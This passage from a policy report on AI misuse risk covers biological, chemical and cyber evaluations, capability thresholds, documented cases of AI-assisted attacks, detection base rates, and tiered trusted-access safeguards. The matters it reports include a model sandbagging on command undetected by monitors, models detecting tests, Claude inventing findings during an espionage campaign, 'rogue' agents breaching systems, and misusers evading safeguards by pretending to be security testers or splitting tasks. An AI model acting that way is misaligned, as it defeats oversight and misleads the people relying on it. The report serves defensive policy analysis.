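OpenAI's published cyber comparisons do not, strictly speaking, measure uplift, because none compares people with the model to people without it. Comparing a model with its predecessor comes closer to measuring marginal risk, since attackers may already have the older one. Marginal risk also depends on cost. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of its predecessor's, assuming both models have the same price per unit of text. An attacker with a fixed budget could expect about three times as many successes,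 even on targets the older model could break into.

### Chemical risk

There is much less evidence about chemical weapons than about biological weapons. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability together, but all eight current tests it lists for the category are biological. It says it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is more severe, and it uses the biological results to judge the whole category. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk and nine on biological risk.

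Prioritizing biology is reasonable because a pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person. But a model's skill with virus experiments is weak evidence of its skill with chemical synthesis, and an attacker using chemicals may face different obstacles, such as controls on the sale of ingredients. Hong and colleagues' trial covered only biology. A "High" rating for chemical capability is therefore mostly an inference from biology, and it could be too high or too low.

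### Whether the tests overstate or understate the risk

Hong and colleagues argue that knowledge tests leave out much of what laboratory work requires, such as manual skill and persistence through a long procedure. Their trial supports this, because models that outscored most virologists on written tests did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since an attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies and avoid notice while using them.

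Others worry that tests understate the risk because of weak elicitation, where testers or users fail to get the best out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. METR reports that 40% of participants with models in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it, and a more practiced user might have got further. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound because better prompts, more time or further training could bring out more ability.

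In the laboratory, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct those errors without anyone becoming more skilled at lab work. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting people than one would conclude from its headline numbers.

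The trial is also old. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The newest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those its participants used. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker exams are still informative. It also wants studies of whether models help teams of experts with new weapons, which would be harder to run. A trial with undergraduates gives little information about that danger.

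Tests of current models have moved toward longer tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own work. This tests much more than an exam does, but a simulation leaves out the physical work.

Newer models bring another source of error, because they may detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about this with the newer model, whose scores on some biology tests fell slightly. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that a model has hidden an ability unprompted,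 but it shows that one can do so when told to, which makes a low score less reassuring.

On balance, the laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it reveals little about the models of late 2026. Knowledge scores cannot establish whether those newer models would do so.

### From test results to thresholds

Developers have to make decisions with the evidence as it stands. The largest have set capability thresholds in advance that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" in each field it tracks. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels," at which it expects a model to pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections.

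OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test and then makes an overall judgment. For the biology tests that measure how much a model could help novices, the threshold is mostly set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of these four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High capability as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

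The tests for Critical biological capability ask models to predict the results of experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. GPT-6 Astra met none of the four thresholds. On the protein test it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says that such thresholds are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a score just below a threshold would be weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

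| Threshold | What the model could do | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra High |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra fall below it |
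| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reach it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | Anthropic treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to do this |
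| Anthropic, CB-2 (chemical and biological) | Help even expert teams create new weapons that could do more harm than any past event | Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below it |

Developers sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold without having demonstrated the danger. When Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science education. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High in biology in 2025 without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The laboratory trial that found no significant effect took place that summer, but it does not contradict either decision, because neither company claimed to have measured such an effect.

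When models scored below experts, a low score was a good reason to rule out a danger. Models now beat experts on most of these exams, and a high score neither confirms nor rules out the danger. Only slower and more expensive studies can help settle whether it exists.

The evidence for Critical cyber capability is more direct. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule this out and that it had rated earlier models High. It then observed GPT-6 Astra breaking into real products. Findings like this have led companies to restrict access. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find software flaws.

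In biology, the dispute now concerns experts rather than novices. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 because it made experiments too complicated and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined Anthropic's later decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. To their knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for this threshold in May 2026.

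Anthropic's February 2026 policy also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview findings. This fits the formula for expected harm better, because a capability threshold mainly concerns the chance of success and the severity of what a model makes possible, and cannot show how many people will try.

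### Protein design

SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra on protein design, which has both medical and dangerous uses. According to OpenAI, two versions of the model were the first SecureBio had seen succeed within the task's limits on time and computing power.

In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability, a model predicts how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. A virus must bind to a protein on a cell's surface before it can enter, and many medicines also work by binding to a particular protein. OpenAI notes that good predictions could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but that the same ability could be relevant to a threat. Another test uses a well-studied human protein and measurements from a company that serves drug developers. OpenAI includes it because predicting how a small change alters a protein could also help someone make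 a pathogen more harmful.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics under "beneficial" capabilities, and the coronavirus and human protein tests under its assessment of danger. The two groups probably draw on much of the same knowledge. Training a model to be worse at predicting what proteins do would lower its danger score, but would also make it less useful to people who design medicines.

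## Legitimate users as the threat actors

Skills like protein design are dual use, so a developer also has to consider who is asking a model for help and why. Access control, the usual way companies decide who may use a system, handles identity and permission well but reveals very little about a user's purpose.

### Identity, permission and purpose

Access control consists of authentication, which checks who somebody is, for example with a password, and authorization, which determines what that person may do. When a nurse at a small clinic logs in, the system lets her open patients' files because her job requires it. Suppose one of the patients is her neighbor. She passes both checks whether she opens his file to prepare for his appointment or to snoop out of curiosity.

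The difference is her intent. A computer can check a password or a permission against a stored record, but nobody can give it a record of people's purposes. The clinic could make her type a reason before each file opens. That might deter some snooping and give an investigator something to check later, but she could falsely type "appointment". Intent can also change, as when a student learns something in good faith and misuses it a year later.

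Clinics can mostly tolerate this gap because the permissions they grant are narrow. The nurse can open only certain files, and each has an obvious proper use. A customer of a general-purpose model is allowed to ask about almost anything, so authorization rules out much less.

A user can create a danger without intending harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a scoring system that Anthropic uses for misuse. The system adds up scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. The paper gives the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces working attack code that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give this case a risk of zero because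 the beginner had no harmful intent. The drawback of adding is that the total measures how concerning a case is and cannot be used to predict whether an attack would succeed.

### Customers and insiders

A customer who misuses a model looks much like a human insider threat, such as an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access against the organization. Both have valid accounts and may stay within their permissions.

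An employee who sells a clinic's records hurts the clinic, which may lose patients and pay fines, so the clinic has a strong reason to look for such people. But a customer who uses an AI model to rob another business hurts strangers to the AI company. The company may lose nothing, and even earn a fee, unless the story becomes public or a court makes it pay. The company's own losses are therefore a poor guide to how much it should spend on finding misuse.

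Employers also know far more about their staff. They check references and see people at work, and colleagues may notice when something is wrong. An AI company may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card, and it may have millions of customers.

The comparison fits better when customers do hurt the provider. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of secretly collecting answers from its model Claude to train a rival, a practice called illicit distillation. Anthropic counted more than 151 million of their exchanges between May and July 2026. It had a commercial reason to investigate these accounts, which it would not have had if they had harmed only other people.

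### The developer's own staff

AI companies also have actual insiders, employees and contractors who can use models before release or without the usual safeguards. The contractors in Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapon planning had this kind of access. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

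None of the incidents below involves a developer's own employee, but this is only weak reassurance. The public would normally depend on the company to report such a case, and the company would have good reasons not to.

Criminals are interested in unreleased models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed every time. A dishonest employee who already had access to the model would not need any of these methods.

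Ordinary insider controls should help against an employee who acts alone. A company can limit who may use an unreleased model, keep records that users cannot alter, and require a second person to approve dangerous work. These controls are less suited to harmful use ordered by senior managers, because every login and approval may be valid and the people who review the records work for those managers.

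### Kinds of users

Users who might contribute to harm have little in common, and their intent is hard to judge for different reasons.

| Kind of user | Example | Why intent is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | People with few technical skills who developed ransomware with Claude | Beginners ask many innocent coding questions |
| Skilled criminals | Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group | Professional security testers do similar work |
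| State groups | Spies who used Claude to break into companies and government agencies | They can pose as an ordinary business |
| Careless researchers | Scientists whose work could make a virus more dangerous, on purpose or by accident | The same research could lead to a vaccine |
| People who split a task across accounts or models | A weapons team in Yemen that divided its work among many sessions | Each part may look harmless, and no single provider may see the whole |
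| The developer's own staff | None in these reports | Testing dangerous abilities may be part of the job |

The categories overlap. One Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated in 2026 targeted roughly 50 organizations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. Skill is becoming less useful for judging how dangerous someone is. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

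Even a user's complete history can look innocent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretenses. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and applications, and another 26% was general programming. The harm was that their wages were intended to fund North Korea's weapons programs. The code gave a filter for dangerous answers no grounds to block it, so Anthropic needed to know who was asking.

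### Documented cases

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort money. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped break into networks, selected which data to take, and analyzed victims' finances to suggest a ransom. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this type of activity.

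In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

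However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Newer models may need less checking.

Both sets of users falsely described their work as legitimate security testing. Real testers do try to break into their clients' networks, but with the network owner's permission. A model provider usually has no record of that permission.

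Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. One actor, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, automated much of a campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

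The activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Authentication failed because the company's system identified the activist as the customer. Better account protection would help against this kind of misuse, but not against someone who signs up and pays.

The weapons team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon.

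In biology, Anthropic describes five cases of scientists doing research that could also support weapons development, but does not claim that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. In another case, the much newer Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

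Two other cases involved toxins. The biology filter let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that only trusted access programs, which vet users first, can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

Other companies' models have the same problem. Google has reported AI-assisted attacks, and OpenAI has warned about illicit distillation since early 2025. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. This was a test, but it suggests that someone who meant harm could have received similar plans.

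Some break-ins involved no malicious user. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. It calls the agents "rogue," so these breaches belong with the problem of models acting on their own initiative.

### What threat reports cannot show

A provider can report only the misuse it finds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources of leads as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Someone who escapes all of these will not appear in the reports, and neither will someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

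Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they are also a poor guide to typical misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because it had enough information about them. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Nobody can calculate an overall rate of misuse from these figures without knowing how many malicious users went undetected.

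The reports are also weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic can see what Claude did for a criminal, but not what the same criminal would have done with another tool. It tries to judge the difference from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which is reasonable but lacks a comparison group. A provider also may not see what happens after the user closes the chat window, and it has a commercial interest in looking vigilant.

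Evidence from outside the companies can fill some of the gaps. In August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Juelich's study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and a rival faction. Former Boko Haram members told her they had begun using AI years earlier. In one of the study's stories, as dexteringram retells it in *The handler was the app*, a commander asked a chatbot how his fighters' motorcycles could clear the trenches around military bases, much the same question a stunt rider might ask, and the fighters later captured a base.

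Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate in interviews. Their accounts also cannot show that an attack would have failed without the chatbot.

### Predictions about a first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It contains nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

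One of its authors, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, told Pazzanese that a major event means a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. Casper and the group expect the main danger to come from biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and expect the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

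The documented crimes are far below this threshold. If all 17 organizations in the 2025 extortion case had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, although the damage to victims could have exceeded the ransoms.

Casper's prediction about models would be wrong if the attacker used a well-safeguarded closed model. But after an attack, people would probably be tempted to call any safeguards that had failed "poor." The prediction can be properly tested only if the judges agree in advance on what good safeguards are.

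Other terrorism researchers expect less dramatic change. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Both views allow for a rare disaster, since a technology can change most attacks only slightly and still make one much worse. The preference for cheap tools is also less reassuring now that many people can use a capable chatbot for free.

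### The base-rate problem

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and a very good detector that catches 95% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In this invented example, the detector would catch 950 malicious users but also flag about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the users it flagged would be malicious.

This is the base-rate problem. When almost everyone is innocent, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If *m* is the malicious share of users, *d* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, then:

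share of alarms that are right = *md* ÷ (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Now suppose the provider offers a dangerous capability only to 50,000 vetted users, and the vetting does nothing to reduce the rate of malice.

| | All users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 0.5 on average |
| True alarms | 950 | About 0.5 on average |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 50 |
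| Share of alarms that are right | 0.94% | 0.94% |

The same share produces very different workloads. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the larger group's alarms would take about 50 people working full time for a year, while one person could check the smaller group's 50 alarms in a little over a week. That person should expect most of the alarms to be false, and there is a better than even chance that all of them are.

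Successful vetting would make an even larger share of the alarms false, because a smaller share of the remaining users would be malicious. Vetting would still help, since the provider would have fewer dangerous users and could call a vetted scientist's employer to ask about an alarm. But vetted programs also attract attackers, and Anthropic has seen groups try to get into them, so the share of malicious users might not fall as far as the provider hopes.

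Catching the last 5% of malicious users would barely improve accuracy, since only about 1% of alarms would be correct even then. Cutting the false-flag rate by 99% instead would raise that share to about 49%.

If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the users who failed both would be malicious. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a professional security tester who looks like a criminal to one detector is likely to look like one to another.

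How a provider should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it banned everyone the first detector flagged, it would ban about 105 innocent people for each malicious one. Declining one answer or asking for more information would harm an innocent user much less. A provider might reasonably accept many more false alarms for help with a pathogen, where missing a single malicious user could do enormous harm, than for ordinary fraud.

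### The privacy cost of monitoring

To find 950 malicious users in the example, the provider has to scan the conversations of all 100 million users. If employees then check every alarm, they read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, who may have written about an illness, a divorce or an employer's secrets.

Reviewing messages one at a time exposes less about users but makes their intent harder to judge. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic found that the tasks appeared legitimate when viewed separately. A reviewer might have to connect weeks of a user's messages to see a harmful plan, which requires the provider to keep those messages.

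Some business customers use services that do not retain their conversations, often for good reasons. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires some data retention, along with information about users and their institutions. But thieves could steal stored private conversations, so a provider that retains more data to limit misuse has a larger confidentiality risk to manage.

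Monitoring can also expose people to governments. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It shares some investigation findings with authorities. In its published biology cases, it withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them.

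Even people who never chose the provider may lose some privacy. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and some of their requests contained sensitive information. Investigating these requests exposed Anthropic to conversations it had no agreement with those customers to see.

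A provider can reduce the loss of privacy by having software screen conversations first, limiting how long it keeps them, and reserving closer monitoring for people who use its most dangerous capabilities. The last option would spare most customers, but a vaccine researcher would be monitored more closely than someone who wants help with a recipe.

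## Access control for capabilities as well as accounts

A company that wants to watch vaccine researchers more closely than home cooks has to tell their uses of a model apart, and it would do better still to give the two groups different abilities. A clinic can let a nurse open patients' charts but not the payroll because it stores the two separately. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to answer questions about bread and bird flu, so the company has to control what the model will do for each user, usually by judging requests in real time.

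Any person or system that makes millions of such judgments will get some wrong. AI companies therefore combine several imperfect measures, an approach that security engineers call defense in depth.

### Refusals, classifiers and a weaker model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public on June 9. They include trained refusals, reviews of past use, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can stop the model from replying.

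To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules for what to allow and block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that experts inside and outside the company comment on the rules. Anthropic then turns the rules into training data, retrains the classifier and checks that it still catches harmful requests.

Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to Opus 5. This still gives users with innocent questions a decent answer, without giving those with harmful purposes as much help as the best model could.

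How much a fallback reduces risk depends on how capable the fallback model is, and weaker models keep improving. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, from the same line as the fallback models, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic offered only to vetted users, scored 61.7%. If a company keeps updating its fallback, it may soon be sending risky requests to a model as capable as the one it recently restricted, so the fallback needs strong safeguards of its own.

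No known safeguard is fully resistant to jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model so.

### How cautious a classifier should be

A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Let *M* be the cost of the first mistake, *B* the cost of the second, and *p* the chance that a particular request is harmful. Blocking is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as:

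*p* > *B* ÷ (*M* + *B*)

If a company thinks that missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Among requests just above that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 people it blocks are innocent. This follows from the company's estimate of the stakes, even though it looks absurd to each innocent person blocked.

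Anthropic does something similar without publishing numbers. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, calls this a "safety margin," and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the cyber classifier covered offensive work in general, including reconnaissance, movement through a network and exploit writing.

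Handing blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of wrongful blocks, so the company can block far more. If a decent answer from the weaker model reduces that harm by three quarters, the threshold for blocking in the example drops from one chance in 1,000 to about one in 4,000, provided that the answer does no harm itself.

Vetting changes *p* instead. An ambiguous question about breaking into a server might have one chance in 500 of being harmful when it comes from the general public, and one in 50,000 when it comes from a hospital's verified security team. (These numbers are invented too.) With the line at one in 1,000, the company should block the question from the public and answer the same question from the security team. This is the basic argument for trusted access, in which a company gives vetted users capabilities it withholds from ordinary accounts.

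### One request through three accounts

In the earlier example of a harm without a breach, a user gives a model a program's code and asks it to find flaws.

In June, Opus 4.8 would probably have answered an ordinary user's request to look for flaws, because Anthropic considered such requests ambiguous and blocked them on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 lets ordinary users search for flaws. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests (simulated attacks to see what an intruder could do) or scan compiled programs (for which the user lacks the original code) still go to an Opus model, whose own safeguards may also interrupt them.

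The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that ordinary users can look for flaws in their own source code. But a classifier cannot determine who owns a few thousand lines of code, and anyone can download open-source code. So the thief in the example would have a good chance of learning about the flaw from an ordinary account today. He would then have to write the exploit himself or find another model to do it. Anthropic has accepted some risk so that programmers can repair their software.

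Verified users can do more with the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* currently has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a government photo ID, a description of their work and sometimes a live selfie. Once approved, they may confirm that a flaw is real and analyze malicious software. Developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is only for organizations whose testers attack systems with the owner's permission.

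The invited account belongs to a member of Project Glasswing, the group of organizations that Anthropic chose in April to use its first Mythos model. Anthropic is moving these members to its highest tier, Specialized Access. Other organizations can now apply for this tier, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

| What the user asks for | Ordinary account | Defense Access | Specialized Access |
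|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the user's own source code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A check that a flaw is real | Safeguards may interrupt | Allowed | Allowed |
| A working exploit for an authorized test | Goes to a weaker model | Needs a higher tier | Allowed |
| An authorized test attack on a power grid's systems | Goes to a weaker model | Needs a higher tier | Allowed |
| Extortion or mass destruction of data | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

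Even approved users run into refusals for work their tier allows. Anthropic warns them of this and says it is still refining the safeguards. The tier sets what is allowed, but a classifier still has to estimate whether each request falls within it.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that users get only the access their work requires. Applied to a model, it limits which kinds of help a person can get, for what purpose and in what form.

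Anthropic's terms apply the rule by limiting Red Team Access to 75 people and Specialized Access to 25. An organization that exceeds its limit on the API loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Administrators should treat each grant "like any other privileged access," give most of the security team only the lowest tier, and give no access to employees who don't work in security. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so a penetration tester who asks about biological viruses meets the same safeguards as before.

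Approval covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and its clients may receive finished reports but not prompt the model. Without these limits, an approved firm could resell the capability to people nobody had vetted.

A company can also limit the form of the model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a service in which users receive only flaws the model has found or patches it suggests. A request to steal data would fail, and a person must approve each fix. This is closer to traditional least privilege than a chat window is, because the service has few types of output and its designers can consider each one.

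OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security model released on November 5, to stay within the scope that researchers set for a test. This adds a limit inside the model that should help keep an agent from moving from a client's network into a stranger's, but it offers little protection when the user sets a criminal scope.

Capabilities are harder to divide than files, though. The programmer Andrew O'Shei points out that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it (O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*). A nurse who can read a chart learns nothing about the payroll, but a user who receives a precise account of a flaw is part of the way to an attack. Withholding the exploit still makes a difference to a novice, who could not write it alone, but matters much less to an expert.

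### Monitoring and stored conversations

Real-time checks cover one exchange at a time, so companies also keep records. By default, Anthropic stores conversations with Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it generally requires data retention for its cyber program.

For customers that cannot accept this, Anthropic has developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls. Software checks them for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is generally available, organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the cyber program for internal work without storing anything.

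This protects privacy well and should catch a rogue employee, but it is weaker if the firm's managers order the harmful use. The exemption is a larger gap, because an investigator who learns of an attack months later may find no conversations to read.

### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February with automated identity checks, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a model for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

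GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, and OpenAI rates its cyber capability Critical. It reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them, more than five times as many as an earlier OpenAI model did with the same setup (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). Customers need Daybreak Red membership and further approval to use it. They must also log in through a central company account with more than one proof of identity, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*.

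Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received Claude Mythos Preview in April. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally and said that releasing models in the same class more widely would require better safeguards. In June it invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

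A week later Anthropic began selling the capability more widely by releasing one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since, apart from a suspension in June under a US government order, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one underlying model.

| Model | First users | Users by December 2026 |
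|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos models | In April, 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations | Vetted organizations, and verified individuals in the lowest cyber tier |
| Claude Fable models, with stronger safeguards | In June, the public | The public |
| GPT-Rosalind, for the life sciences | In April, qualified business customers in the US | Eligible organizations worldwide |
| GPT-6 Cyber | In November, selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI plans to include all Daybreak Red customers |

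Access to Mythos models has widened quickly. In April, an independent researcher could use one only if they belonged to one of about 50 organizations. By December, the same person could apply with a passport and a paid account, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A quick decision helps people who have servers to defend, but it leaves little time to investigate applicants Anthropic doesn't know.

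### Biology and "Know Your Scientist"

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

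Controlling access to dangerous capabilities is difficult partly because beneficial and harmful work can involve the same topics. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A filter can recognize the topic in both cases, but the topic alone doesn't distinguish a doctor from a poisoner.

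*Know Your Scientist*, a 2026 proposal modeled on banks' "know your customer" checks, argues from this that content filters suit biology badly. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so a filter that looks for known dangers may miss a new one. The proposal would put more weight on the user, with three tiers of checks:

1. Universities and other research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.
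2. Software compares the model's outputs with known dangerous sequences and functions.
3. The provider watches for use that does not match the research a scientist has declared.

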